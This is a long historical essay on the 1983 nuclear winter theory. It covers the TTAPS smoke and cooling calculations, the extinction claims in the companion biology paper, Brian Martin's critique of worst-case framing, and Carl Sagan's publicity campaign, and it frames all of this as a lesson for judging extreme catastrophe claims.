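# The nuclear winter controversy and what it suggests about extreme catastrophe claims in arms and AI policy

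## Nuclear arms policy and the known effects of nuclear war before 1983

Nuclear winter is a severe cooling of the Earth's surface, lasting months or years, that would follow if nuclear weapons started enough fires for the smoke to block out the sun. Five American scientists named it in 1983, and some of their colleagues warned that humanity might die out. Later models showed milder cooling. Did the direst projections help the case for cutting nuclear arsenals, or did they hurt the scientists who made them? How far does the answer apply to current estimates of catastrophe from artificial intelligence?

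### Arsenals, deterrence and protest

In 1982 the United States and the Soviet Union held more than 50,000 nuclear warheads between them, according to Fishman, Birks and colleagues (2023) in *A Tribute to Paul Crutzen (1933–2021)*. *The New Republic* gives a peak of 64,000 in 1986. Their combined explosive power, usually measured in megatons (Mt), is less certain. One megaton is the energy of one million tons of TNT, or more than sixty Hiroshima bombs. *The New Republic* puts the 1986 total near 20,000 Mt, while a war scenario published in 1982 by the Swedish environmental journal *Ambio* assumed about 12,000 Mt for 1985.

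Both governments justified these weapons as a deterrent. Each hoped to prevent an attack by threatening retaliation that no attacker could accept. The threat works only if enough weapons survive an attack to carry it out, so both sides feared a first strike, an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be used. During the 1970s both sides began putting several independently aimed warheads, known as MIRVs, on a single missile. One missile could now threaten several enemy missiles in their silos, which gave a side that feared losing its own a reason to fire early. MIRVs also made the typical warhead smaller, which changed the expected effects of a nuclear war on the atmosphere.

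In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe in response to Soviet SS-20s. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against them in October 1983, and the first missiles arrived the following month. Opponents in the United States rallied around a simpler demand, a nuclear freeze. The freeze campaign, which grew out of a 1980 proposal by the arms researcher Randall Forsberg, called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983. A freeze would have left every existing warhead in place, far short of the cuts that some nuclear winter scientists later demanded.

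In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a different approach, a defence that could shoot down missiles in flight, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Supporters saw it as a way to stop relying on the threat of retaliation. Critics replied that an imperfect defence would most help the side that struck first, because it would have to stop only the few missiles the other side had left. Reagan later cited nuclear winter as an argument for the system.

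### Blast, heat and fallout

Everyone in the nuclear winter controversy already knew that nuclear war would be a disaster, and military planners had mostly measured the damage by blast. The National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects* (1985) describes how strategists debated into the early 1960s whether blast or fire should count as the main means of destruction. They chose blast because every explosion was certain to produce it, and treated fire as a secondary effect.

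That was a reasonable choice for picking targets, but it drew attention away from a large effect. The heat flash from a nuclear explosion lights fires over a wide area, and these can merge into a firestorm, a mass fire whose rising central column draws in winds from all sides. Hamburg burned this way in 1943 and Hiroshima in 1945. The column can also carry smoke very high. Studies of fire covered burns and destroyed buildings but included little about where the smoke went.

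Fallout had received far more study, largely because of an accident. In March 1954 the 15 Mt Bravo test on Bikini Atoll sucked up coral and soil, made them radioactive and dropped them downwind. About six hours after the explosion, ash began to fall on the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon*, some 90 miles away, and on the inhabited atoll of Rongelap, 100 miles away, as the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recounts in *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*. Fallout gave people outside the target area a reason to worry about nuclear war, and by the end of the 1970s official analysts had quantified the danger.

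The Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *The Effects of Nuclear War*, estimated for the US Congress that a 6,500 Mt attack on American military and economic targets would cause between 900,000 and 9 million cancer deaths outside the United States. It estimated that even an attack confined to American missile silos, the classic first strike, would kill 400,000 to 3.8 million people abroad. These figures are appalling, but they are a small fraction of a world population that then exceeded four billion, and most of the fallout would come down between 30 and 60 degrees north. A government in the Southern Hemisphere could conclude from them that its country would survive a superpower war. A 1975 newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive described a National Academy of Sciences study in similar terms, saying that distant, uninvolved countries might survive and that most of the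 ill effects would be gone within 25 years.

### The ozone warning and its decline

The same Academy study contained one finding that did threaten distant countries. Ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 km up at middle latitudes, shields the surface from harmful ultraviolet light. A nuclear fireball heats air well past 2,000 K, at which point nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitric oxide (NO). The air then cools too quickly for the reaction to reverse. Any NO that reaches the stratosphere attacks ozone in a loop:

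NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

O + NO₂ → NO + O₂

The NO comes out of the loop intact and starts again, so a modest amount can remove a great deal of ozone.

Chemists knew this loop from a dispute over supersonic airliners. Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric scientist, and the American chemist Harold Johnston had warned that the planes' exhaust might thin the ozone layer. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, notes the irony that researchers first examined the effect of past bomb tests on ozone to show that the airliners were harmless. By 1974 others had asked what a full-scale nuclear war would do to ozone. In 1975 the Academy estimated that a 10,000 Mt war would destroy 30 to 70 percent of the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere and 20 to 40 percent over the Southern, and that most of it would return within a decade.

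That estimate depended on large bombs, because their clouds rise higher. In *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War* (1982), Crutzen and the American chemist John Birks give a rule of thumb based on test data. For a yield of Y megatons, the cloud settles between 13Y^0.2 and 22Y^0.2 kilometres up. A 10 Mt bomb leaves its NO between about 21 and 35 km, inside the ozone layer. For a 100-kiloton warhead, the range is about 8 to 14 km, mostly below the ozone layer.

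As MIRVs replaced single large warheads, the danger to the ozone layer shrank, and revisions to the chemistry lowered the estimated danger further. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1979 that serious depletion would probably take a thousand or more explosions of substantially over 1 Mt each, or explosions at high altitude. It did not rule out the danger, and it added that the theory would likely change again.

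Three years later the journalist Jonathan Schell made ozone loss the main physical basis for the decade's most widely read argument about nuclear war. In *The Fate of the Earth*, which ran as articles in the *New Yorker* in February 1982 and came out as a book that spring, he argued that a nuclear holocaust might extinguish the human species. He reasoned that the risk may be fractional but the stake is infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity." Once we know that extinction is possible, he concluded, we have "no right to gamble" and should act as though it were certain.

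Schell was more careful about the science than this suggests. He wrote that it would be a misrepresentation either to call extinction certain or to rule it out, and he allowed that the effects on ozone might be moderate. Martin still concludes that the basis for predicting massive ozone destruction had "largely evaporated" by the time Schell relied on it, and the 1979 assessment supports this.

If any chance of extinction settles the matter, a lower estimate of ozone loss does not weaken the argument unless it brings that chance to zero. But an infinite stake multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the argument cannot show that a world with 5,000 warheads is safer than a world with 50,000, or that one treaty is better than another. Ranking policies requires estimates of the probabilities, and those depend on the atmospheric science.

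Schell's book had an effect despite its weak science. McMahan (1982), in *The End of the Future*, gave the Reagan administration's "bellicose posturing" most of the credit for alerting Americans to the danger of nuclear war, but thought that Schell had also given the campaign against the arms race considerable inspiration. So a dire projection could move people even after specialists had begun to back away from it. It is hard to know whether it would have continued to do so, since a new projection soon replaced it.

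### Crutzen and Birks find the smoke

In the autumn of 1981, *Ambio*, a journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, invited Crutzen to write about the atmosphere for a special issue on nuclear war. He brought in Birks, who had just arrived at the Max Planck Institute in Mainz on sabbatical and had studied bomb tests and ozone as a graduate student. According to Fishman and colleagues, Crutzen and Birks planned to update the ozone estimates with Crutzen's newer computer model.

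The journal gave all its contributors the same hypothetical war, which begins in June 1985 and uses 14,741 warheads with a total yield of about 5,750 Mt, or an average of roughly 0.4 Mt each. Birks calculated how much NO the explosions would produce and at what heights, and Crutzen entered the results into the model. To their surprise, it showed no significant loss of ozone. Only a little over 1 percent of the NO had entered the atmosphere at 18 km or higher, compared with half in the older scenarios, which used bombs of 1 and 10 Mt. When they added some multi-megaton explosions, the model again showed a loss of about half of the Northern Hemisphere's ozone, so the ozone chemistry still held and the different result came from the change in weapons.

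This left a great deal of NO in the lower atmosphere, where it helps to create ozone as a pollutant. Crutzen and Birks therefore asked whether a war would cover the hemisphere in smog. Fires would supply more NO and also hydrocarbons, which smog needs to form, and Crutzen had recently been studying emissions from burning vegetation in Brazil. But smog also needs sunlight. The forest-fire literature they were using for emissions contained a lot about smoke, and they thought to check how much light would get through.

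They assumed that one million square kilometres of forest would burn, about the combined area of Denmark, Norway and Sweden and some twenty times what wildfires then burned in a year. Two methods of estimating the smoke gave 200 and 400 teragrams (Tg), or 200 and 400 million metric tons. The fires would last two months, but rain and settling would remove each particle after five to ten days, so only part of the smoke would be in the air at any time. Spread over half the Northern Hemisphere, that part would amount to between 0.1 and 0.5 grams above each square metre of ground.

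The next quantity is optical depth, a measure of how much a layer blocks light. Each gram of forest smoke blocks about 4 to 9 square metres of light, and multiplying this by the grams overhead gives an optical depth between 0.4 and 4.5. The share of the direct solar beam that gets through is e raised to minus the optical depth. At a depth of 2 about 14 percent arrives, and at a depth of 4 less than 2 percent. Crutzen and Birks concluded that noon sunlight in summer would fall by a factor of between 2 and 150. (The rounded inputs above give about 1.5 to 90. A slanting sun would account for some of the difference.)

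A range from 2 to 150 covers everything from a heavily overcast day to near-darkness. It is this wide because light falls exponentially as smoke increases, so modest uncertainty about the smoke produces enormous uncertainty about the light. The formula also covers only direct sunlight. Smoke scatters some light as well as absorbing it, and part of the scattered light still reaches the ground. The darkness therefore depends heavily on soot, the black and strongly absorbing part of smoke, which made up about a quarter of the forest smoke in their account.

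The largest omission was urban and industrial fires, which Crutzen and Birks wrote "may be enormously important" but left out of the calculation for lack of data. They also considered their assumptions about forests and about burning oil and gas wells too low. Even so, they expected farming in the Northern Hemisphere to fail almost completely if the war came in the growing season. They did not predict human extinction, but they doubted that more than a small fraction of the initial survivors at middle and high latitudes would escape famine and disease in the following year.

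Crutzen and Birks did not calculate surface temperature either. Spencer Weart writes in his history *Wintry Doom* (American Institute of Physics, 2022) that Crutzen concluded a war could bring a "frozen twilight", but the 1982 paper mentions only the twilight. Crutzen and Birks expected "important changes in land surface temperatures", but thought that "little can be said with confidence" about climate in general. They thought extra ozone and methane might warm the surface and that the smoke would temporarily alter the heat balance. They noted that the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa had put up a comparable quantity of particles and affected global temperatures for only a few years, but cautioned that volcanic particles and smoke differ.

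The 1975 Academy study had also relied on evidence from Krakatoa, and had concluded that dust from a 10,000 Mt war would cool the Earth only slightly. Researchers had been studying dust since the 1950s. A few writers had mentioned smoke, but Physics Today reported in 1985 that nobody had treated it quantitatively before Crutzen and Birks. There had been at least one hint of its effects. Crutzen and Birks describe how smoke from forest fires in western Canada drifted over Washington, D.C., in September 1950 and halved the sunlight there. According to Physics Today, the smoke also kept the city's daytime temperature several degrees Celsius below the forecast. The first temperature calculation for a whole war came eighteen months after the *Ambio* paper, when the five scientists who coined "nuclear winter" added smoke from burning cities and found that continental interiors could freeze in summer.

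## The 1983 calculations of darkness, cold and extinction

The 1983 calculations grew out of research on dust. Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University, had worked on NASA's missions to Mars, which has enormous dust storms. With James Pollack and Brian Toon of NASA's Ames Research Center, he then applied the methods used to study those storms to volcanoes on Earth. Sagan wrote in *Parade* magazine in 1983 that their calculations put the cooling after a major eruption at a fraction of a degree, in good agreement with measurements. Richard Turco, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for many years, and Thomas Ackerman joined them to work on nuclear war. In December 1983 *Science* published the result, *Nuclear Winter*, by Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983). The group is usually known as TTAPS, from the initials of their surnames.

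The agreement with volcanoes showed that the model could calculate roughly the right cooling from a known quantity of particles when the cooling was small. But volcanoes provide no evidence of how much smoke a burning city makes, and their particles absorb much less sunlight than soot does.

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) breaks the problem into a chain of steps that also fits the 1983 work. A war scenario determines what burns, the fuel determines the smoke, the smoke rises to some height and spreads, and the ground below it cools. Nobody can test the whole chain without a nuclear war, so scientists have to work out each step separately and multiply the results.

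### The wars

TTAPS ran several dozen scenarios, and Sagan (1983) picked out five of them in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article for the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*. For scenarios labelled "severe", the group chose adverse but plausible values for uncertain quantities such as the amount of fine dust.

| Scenario | Total yield (Mt) | Explosions | Yield exploded at the surface | Yield on urban or industrial targets |
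|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5,000 | 10,400 | 57% | 20% |
| Military targets only | 3,000 | 2,250 | 50% | 0 |
| Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Military targets only, severe | 5,000 | 700 | 100% | 0 |
| Full war, severe | 10,000 | 16,160 | 63% | 15% |

The baseline is not an extreme war, as its explosions average a little under half a megaton and its total yield is slightly below the 5,750 Mt that *Ambio* had given its contributors a year earlier. Sagan put the two superpowers' usable arsenals at about 13,000 Mt and expected attacks and technical failures to keep some of that from exploding. He also thought a small nuclear war would be almost impossible to contain, so he considered 5,000 to 7,000 Mt the right range to study.

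Surface explosions matter because they lift dust. A warhead aimed at a missile silo has to explode at or near the ground, where it vaporises and pulverises soil, and the fireball carries the fine particles upward. In the 3,000 Mt scenario, TTAPS assumed that nothing burned, "not a blade of grass" in Sagan's words, so dust caused all the cooling. Land temperatures still fell by roughly 10°C, about as much as in an ice age.

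The superpowers had already exploded hundreds of megatons in atmospheric tests without any detectable effect on climate, which is an obvious objection to the calculations. Sagan answered that the tests were spread over many years and took place over desert scrub, tundra and coral atolls, where they started no fires.

### From fuel to smoke

For the baseline, TTAPS assumed that 12,000 square kilometres of inner city would burn, with 100 kilograms of fuel consumed on each square metre, and that 1.1 percent of the burned material would rise as smoke. They added 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs with much less fuel, 15 kilograms per square metre, but a higher smoke fraction, 3.6 percent. Multiplying these out gives:

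- Inner cities: 1,200 Tg of fuel and about 13 Tg of smoke.
- Suburbs: 3,450 Tg of fuel and about 124 Tg of smoke.

In the baseline case, about nine-tenths of this smoke comes from suburban fires rather than from firestorms in dense city centres.

The 100 Mt attack works differently. A thousand warheads of 100 kilotons each explode above cities, and only inner cities burn. Sagan gives the same fuel per square metre as in the baseline's inner cities but says that 3.3 percent of it rises as smoke, three times the baseline fraction. He also estimates that severe climatic effects begin at about 100 Tg of smoke. At his figures each square kilometre of inner city supplies 3,300 tons, so reaching 100 Tg would take some 30,000 square kilometres, two and a half times the inner-city area that burns in the entire 5,000 Mt war. (The *Science* paper uses different fuel and smoke figures for this attack,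 so the area is only a rough guide.)

A war with one-fiftieth of the baseline's explosive power could produce a comparable climate disaster, but only because every warhead in this scenario hits a city and those cities burn very well. Total megatonnage alone is therefore a poor guide to the effect on climate. Sagan called the small war's effect perhaps the study's "most striking and unexpected consequence", on the condition that the attack targets cities.

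The height of the smoke also mattered, because rain fairly quickly washes particles out of the troposphere, the layer of air that holds most weather. The stratosphere has almost no rain, so fine particles can stay there for about a year. Sagan expected smoke from city fires to reach at least the upper troposphere, and a firestorm could push some of it into the stratosphere. Smoke from forests and grassland would start out low. TTAPS assumed that rain would clean the whole troposphere, but Sagan thought this might be too optimistic, since the upper troposphere can be very dry.

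### From smoke to darkness

How much light would 150 Tg of smoke block? That is slightly more than the 137 Tg worked out above for the baseline's cities and suburbs. The Northern Hemisphere has an area of 2.55 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so an even layer would put 0.59 grams of smoke above each square metre. Suppose, for illustration, that each gram absorbs 5 square metres' worth of light. Then

optical depth = 0.59 × 5 ≈ 2.9

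share of the direct beam that gets through = e^(−2.9) ≈ 5%

The same calculation for other amounts of smoke gives:

| Smoke (Tg) | Optical depth | Direct beam reaching the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 38% |
| 75 | 1.5 | 23% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 14% |
| 150 | 2.9 | 5% |
| 300 | 5.9 | 0.3% |

Halving the smoke from 150 to 75 Tg lets through more than four times as much light. Doubling it to 300 Tg cuts the light by a factor of almost twenty. For a plant this is a large difference. Sagan noted that at a few percent of normal light, many plants approach the point at which photosynthesis barely keeps pace with their own metabolism. At 23 percent they would have a good deal to spare, if the cold did not kill them. (These figures again leave out scattered light.)

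The calculated optical depth could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because it is the product of four estimates: the area burned, the fuel per square metre, the fraction of that fuel that becomes smoke, and the light absorbed per gram of smoke. If the true value of each is 16 percent lower than the estimate, the true optical depth is half the calculated one. In 1983, the uncertainty in each estimate was much larger than 16 percent.

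TTAPS made an error of this size and caught it. Martin reports that, according to the atmospheric scientist Michael MacCracken, a draft of the paper used a baseline war of 10,000 Mt. After receiving comments, the group corrected a factor-of-two error in the density of the smoke and also reduced the baseline to 5,000 Mt. The two changes cancelled out, so the baseline's consequences stayed the same. The 5,000 Mt baseline was a reasonable choice, because other studies had used wars of about that size. But someone who read only the published paper could not know that the draft had needed a war twice as large to produce the same darkness.

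Sagan wrote that particles could build up with only minor effects until they reached a threshold for nuclear winter, after which the effects would quickly become severe. He called the threshold "very rough" and placed it at a few hundred explosions over cities, or 2,000 to 3,000 high-yield explosions at the surface. The light formula shows no sudden change at 100 Tg. In the table, the first 50 Tg of smoke removes more of the direct beam than the next 250 Tg. Temperature depends on more than the direct beam, so it could still have a threshold, but the exponential formula provides no reason to expect one.

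### From darkness to cold

Normally, most of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs passes through the air and warms the ground. The ground gives off infrared radiation, and greenhouse gases trap part of it, which keeps the Earth's surface at an average of about 15°C. If the Earth reflected the same share of sunlight but had no greenhouse effect, its surface would average about −18°C.

Soot absorbs sunlight high in the atmosphere, which heats the smoky air instead of the ground. Infrared from the ground still escapes fairly easily through the smoke, so the ground loses heat faster than it gains it. This leaves warm air above cold air, a temperature inversion that suppresses the vertical mixing that might otherwise bring heat back down. Dust has some of the same effect, but it absorbs much less sunlight than soot and lets more of it reach the ground.

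TTAPS found that many wars of several thousand megatons, including the baseline case, would reduce average light levels to a few percent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. They found that smoke from a 100 Mt attack on cities could keep the hemisphere's average optical depth above 2 for weeks and land temperatures below freezing for months, even in summer. Sagan gives similar light levels for both wars but a different recovery. The temperature returned to within a degree of normal in less than 300 days after the 100 Mt attack, but was still below normal after the baseline war when the calculation stopped at 300 days.

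These results came from a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air. Particles and heat can move up and down, but no wind blows in from the side. The model used sunlight averaged over the whole year, and the group ran it separately for land and ocean. *Climate and Smoke* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1990) later described the 1983 results as first-order estimates.

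A model of this kind can show whether a given quantity of smoke is enough to matter and which inputs most affect the answer. It can also indicate how cold a continental interior might get if no warmth reached it from the sea, and how quickly the cold would fade as the particles fell out of the atmosphere.

The single-column model cannot predict much about conditions at a particular place and date. Oceans store so much heat that Sagan expected them to cool by a few degrees at most, and winds would carry some of their warmth inland. The model leaves out these winds, so its land temperatures are too low, especially near coasts. It also gives the same result for a war in January as for one in July, although a July war would block far more sunlight and happen while crops were in the field. The statement about freezing "even in summer" was therefore an inference from yearly average conditions.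 A single column also cannot represent gaps in the smoke or show whether the smoke would cross the equator.

Sagan told his readers most of this. He wrote that preliminary estimates suggested atmospheric circulation might reduce the cooling by some 30 percent, so that a drop of 40°C would become about 30°C. He then left this correction out of the rest of the article "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out some effects that would make the outcome worse, including the possibility that the heated smoke would stay aloft for more than a year, but he had no numbers for those.

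The 30 percent made little difference to the prediction of famine. Sagan cited an estimate that a cooling of 12 to 15°C alone would eliminate wheat and corn production in the United States, and the eruption of Tambora in 1815 had produced "the year without a summer" with an average global cooling of only about 1°C. By that estimate, the cooling in the baseline could shrink by more than half and still eliminate both American crops. Large errors in the model would therefore invalidate the prediction of deep frost across whole continents, but not necessarily the prediction of famine. Public discussion tended to combine the two predictions under the word "winter".

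### How extinction entered the conclusions

A second paper, *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (Ehrlich et al., 1983), appeared in the same issue of *Science*. The ecologist Paul Ehrlich led its twenty authors, who included Sagan. The paper examined how living things would fare under the cold and darkness, radiation from fallout, and the ultraviolet light that would follow once the smoke cleared.

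Ehrlich and colleagues took the 10,000 Mt severe war as their reference case. It assumed the use of about three-quarters of the world's arsenals, by Sagan's count, and adverse values for the uncertain quantities. Sagan says that daylight in this scenario falls to about 0.1 percent of normal, averaged over the Northern Hemisphere, which corresponds to an optical depth of about 7. Plants could not photosynthesise at all. Martin says that Ehrlich and colleagues had set out to examine the largest war they still considered plausible, and that this war matched the 10,000 Mt scenario after the factor-of-two correction.

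Much of the harm predicted in 1983 was well supported. According to a World Health Organization estimate that Sagan cites, blast, fire and prompt radiation could kill as many as 1.1 billion people and seriously injure a similar number, even before any change in the climate. The ground would then freeze to a depth of about a metre, and survivors would struggle to get fresh water. Cities held about a week's food, and grain stored elsewhere would be hard to move without fuel or working transport. In the 10,000 Mt war, people outdoors across more than 30 percent of northern mid-latitude land would receive more than the average lethal dose of radiation from fallout. Countries that escaped all of these effects would still lose the grain they imported from North America.

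Ehrlich and colleagues concluded that such a war could destroy the biological support systems of civilisation "at least in the Northern Hemisphere". Human extinction would also require the effects to reach the Southern Hemisphere and kill everyone there.

Martin says that Ehrlich and colleagues applied the TTAPS land temperatures to the whole globe when they assessed the biological effects. But those temperatures were for the interior of a continent, without the warming effect of the sea, and most of the Southern Hemisphere is ocean. Sagan himself wrote that the Southern Hemisphere would be less cold and less dark, and that Argentina, Australia and South Africa might at first be able to go on farming if the climatic effects proved small.

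The abstract ends by saying that the human population could conceivably fall to prehistoric levels or below, and that "extinction of the human species itself cannot be excluded". It describes the conclusions as the consensus of a scientific meeting on the subject. The paper's own conclusion adds a condition that the abstract's sentence on human extinction lacks. According to *Could wildlife survive a nuclear winter*, an article for conservationists that quotes and summarises the conclusion, extinction cannot be excluded *if* darkness and cold envelop the entire planet and most of the world's species die out.

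Even the guarded version is hard to evaluate, because "cannot be excluded" covers both a one-in-three chance and a one-in-a-million chance. A meeting can also agree on it easily, since anyone who objects has to show that extinction is impossible. A year earlier, Jonathan Schell had argued that any chance of extinction was unacceptable, which required no stronger claim than this. But Schell had spent much of a book explaining why he thought extinction was possible. Martin points out that Ehrlich and colleagues mention it only in the summary and conclusion and never discuss it in the body of the paper.

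His main complaint is that they list hazards without explaining how everyone could die. He offers the counterexample of Tasmania, an island in the Southern Hemisphere, where the cooling would be least. It has hydroelectric power for heat, and its many sheep could feed its small population through a failed harvest. Ehrlich and colleagues do not consider any place like it.

They might have replied that the hazards would interact. Sagan stressed that nobody had studied cold, darkness, toxic smoke and two kinds of radiation acting together, even in an aquarium, and that the combined damage could be far greater than the sum of the separate effects. He added that two-thirds of all species live within 25 degrees of the equator and are poorly adapted to sudden cold. These are fair reasons to expect surprises, but they support a fear of mass extinction among tropical species more than a fear that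 everyone in Tasmania would die. We also can't tell how severe unknown interactions would be. Tasmania does not prove that humanity would survive, but anyone who predicts human extinction has to explain how everyone there would die.

### Did the choices favour the worst case?

Martin approached nuclear winter as a question in the sociology of science and did not try to judge whether the theory was correct. He argued that a series of technical choices in both papers emphasised the worst case, and that the papers therefore "push" readers towards certain conclusions. He treated the extinction claim as part of this pattern.

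Martin starts with the choice of targets. TTAPS gave no detailed strategic rationale for any of its wars, and he says a cynic might suspect that their common feature was enough smoke or dust to cause nuclear winter. His best example is the 100 Mt attack. He points out that it required a thousand bombs and the burning of a great many cities of suitable size, though many people took it to mean 100 bombs on 100 cities, or concluded that any 100 Mt war would be enough. Martin thought that a militarily realistic 100 Mt attack would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling. He gives no calculation for this, but the figure of 30,000 square kilometres of inner city worked out above supports his view.

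Across its scenarios, TTAPS varied the megatons much more than the smoke. A reader who saw that wars of 100 Mt and 5,000 Mt had similar effects could easily conclude that nuclear winter would follow almost any nuclear war. If the scenarios had instead produced 10, 50, 100 and 200 Tg of smoke, the same model would have shown how strongly the outcome depended on what the attackers hit.

Martin also thought a sharp threshold was convenient for policy because it gives disarmament the target of cutting arsenals below it. TTAPS explained in their text that the oceans would moderate the cold, but their tables and abstract featured the extreme results for land, and most readers and commentators relied on those.

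Martin criticizes the biology paper on more than extinction. Ehrlich and colleagues warned of ozone loss without mentioning that the move to smaller warheads had made this much less of a threat. They described the coming food shortages but left out obvious ways of coping, such as rich countries eating grain instead of feeding it to animals, and people getting by on fewer calories. The paper portrayed poor countries as dependent on imported food, but they also exported food and grew cash crops on land that could feed their own people. Martin is right about the omissions, though some of these remedies assume a working government and transport system, which the war might well have destroyed.

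The charge fits the biology paper better than the TTAPS paper. The TTAPS baseline assumed a war of ordinary size by the standards of the time and used the values the group considered most likely for the uncertain quantities. Its one-dimensional model exaggerated the cold over land, but such models were a normal first step, and the group said what the model left out. The biology paper took the largest war, the adverse values and the land temperatures, and applied them to the entire planet. Each choice can be defended as a way to explore how bad things could get, but together they describe a world that the TTAPS calculation did not predict, even for its worst war.

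### The reasons for showing the worst

Ehrlich and colleagues explained their emphasis in a passage that Martin quotes, writing that "decision-makers should be fully apprised of the potential consequences" of the wars most likely to cause long-term effects. A government deciding whether to risk a nuclear war needs to know about outcomes that are unlikely but irreversible. If scientists reported only their central estimate, they would conceal the part of the problem that matters most.

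Sagan also argued in *Parade* that experts had overlooked important effects of nuclear weapons before and had probably missed others, and he asked what the conservative position is when billions of lives are at stake. The Bravo fallout and the long neglect of smoke support his argument, but the estimated danger to the ozone layer had shrunk since 1975. Past oversights are a reason to expect more surprises, though they do not show whether existing calculations understate or overstate the harm.

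Sagan opened his *Foreign Affairs* article by saying that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than claims with lower stakes. Later in the article he wrote that the calculations "are not, and cannot be, assured prognostications". TTAPS likewise called their results "necessarily imprecise" in the abstract, but added that "the most probable first-order effects are serious."

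That last phrase bears on Martin's suggestion that the two sides disagreed about what they had to prove. The proponents thought it enough to show that the worst might happen, while the critics wanted the most likely outcome and put the burden of proof on the proponents. His description of the proponents fits Ehrlich and colleagues well, but it doesn't quite fit TTAPS, who made a claim about what was probable. If better models later found a much milder result, Ehrlich and colleagues could answer that they had spoken only of possibilities, but TTAPS would have to accept that their central estimate had been wrong.

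Sagan's "margin of safety" blurs the two kinds of claim. An engineer can double a bridge's strength to make it safer without predicting twice as much traffic. Sagan added his margin to the forecast itself, so the later pages give a 40°C drop, although his best information suggested about 30°C. He then used the threshold from the same calculations to argue that the superpowers should give up most of their weapons.

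## Sagan's case for deep arms cuts and the publicity of autumn 1983

Sagan argued in *Foreign Affairs*, an influential policy quarterly, for cutting nuclear arsenals. But most Americans who heard of nuclear winter in 1983 learned of it from a Sunday newspaper supplement and the news coverage that followed, almost eight weeks before *Science* published the calculations.

### The order of events

The campaign grew out of the 1982 issue of *Ambio*. Seitz's *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) reprints a hostile article he wrote in 1986 as a visiting scholar at Harvard. By his account, the president of the Audubon Society sent the issue to Robert Scrivner of the Rockefeller Family Fund. Scrivner then brought together foundations and scientific groups that favoured disarmament, and the organisers recruited about two dozen foundations and more than 100 scientists.

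From 22 to 26 April 1983, almost 100 scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to examine the TTAPS findings. The organisers excluded the press, saying they wanted to avoid sensationalism and premature disclosure. Sagan's article appeared in *Parade* on 30 October. A public conference opened in Washington the next day, where Sagan told the audience he wished his news were "only a ghost story" (Fellman, *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*). The highlight of the conference was a television link with scientists in Moscow. *Science* published the TTAPS paper and its companion paper on biological effects on 23 December.

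The date of the *Foreign Affairs* article is less clear. Sagan cites congressional testimony from 10 November, so he finished it after the conference. Seitz says it came out a week after the two *Science* papers. Whenever it appeared, Sagan lists both papers as still in press, so he had drawn his policy conclusions before most scientists could read the evidence.

Sagan said the group had delayed publication for peer review. The work got more scrutiny than most papers do, at a meeting of almost 100 scientists, but those scientists were invited, and outsiders could not test the inputs before the publicity began. Seitz complains that outsiders could not test them properly even in December, because the *Science* paper left many details to a longer document still "in preparation".

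### Who paid

The conference organisers hired the public relations firm Porter Novelli in April 1983. Seitz says the firm received an $80,000 retainer before the review began. A 1985 critique in *Reason* magazine, also called *Nuclear Winter*, cites an interview in which the firm's chairman, Jack Porter, put the campaign's final cost at $100,000. The figures may differ because the campaign cost more than the retainer. The foundations presumably paid, but neither Seitz nor *Reason* says which ones. Seitz also claims that spending on video and advertising exceeded spending on the science in the 1984 fiscal year, but he gives neither sum.

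Porter described efforts to get the story into *Parade* and onto Phil Donahue's television show. He thought the American invasion of Grenada, a few days before the conference, had helped. Military restrictions left reporters there without news, and they came home needing something else to write about.

Hiring a publicity firm in April shows that the organisers expected the findings to survive review. It doesn't show that they would have ignored a bad result, and comments on the draft led TTAPS to correct a factor-of-two error.

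The group also had a practical reason to make Sagan its spokesman. Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director feared antagonising the Reagan administration. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, Pollack called Sagan, who got the director to drop his objections. The writer David Grinspoon, who knew all five authors, says that Sagan was not a major scientific contributor to the paper but that the group needed his public profile for the controversy ahead. As a result, the public tended to associate the theory with Sagan alone, and their feelings about him affected how they judged it.

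### What *Parade* readers learned

The cover asked, "Would nuclear war be the end of the world?" Smithsonian magazine says more than 10 million Americans received the issue, while Martin gives *Parade* a circulation of 30 million. The abstracts in *Science* were more guarded than the article:

| Subject | Sagan in *Parade* | Abstracts in *Science* |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Arguments remain "on points of detail" | Results are "necessarily imprecise" |
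| Land temperature | −25°C in the 5,000 Mt war | −15 to −25°C in many wars of several thousand megatons |
| Threshold for nuclear winter | "is very low" | "may be very low" |
| Surviving population | "would be reduced to prehistoric levels, or less" | Could conceivably fall to prehistoric levels or below |
| Extinction | "a real possibility" | "cannot be excluded" |

The temperature difference is the least troubling. *Reason* gives a minimum of −23°C for the baseline war, so Sagan was rounding, and he hadn't picked the coldest case. The change from "could conceivably" to "would" in the population forecast matters much more. Sagan attributed these forecasts to "many biologists", but a reader would have thought that biologists expected a collapse to prehistoric numbers, when they had only declined to rule it out.

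Sagan told *Parade* readers that the effects might be milder than calculated, but that further, undiscovered harm was likely. He also conceded that winds would thin the smoke over the Northern Hemisphere, but only *Foreign Affairs* readers were given the 30 percent estimate and a table of scenarios, and told that the model was one-dimensional.

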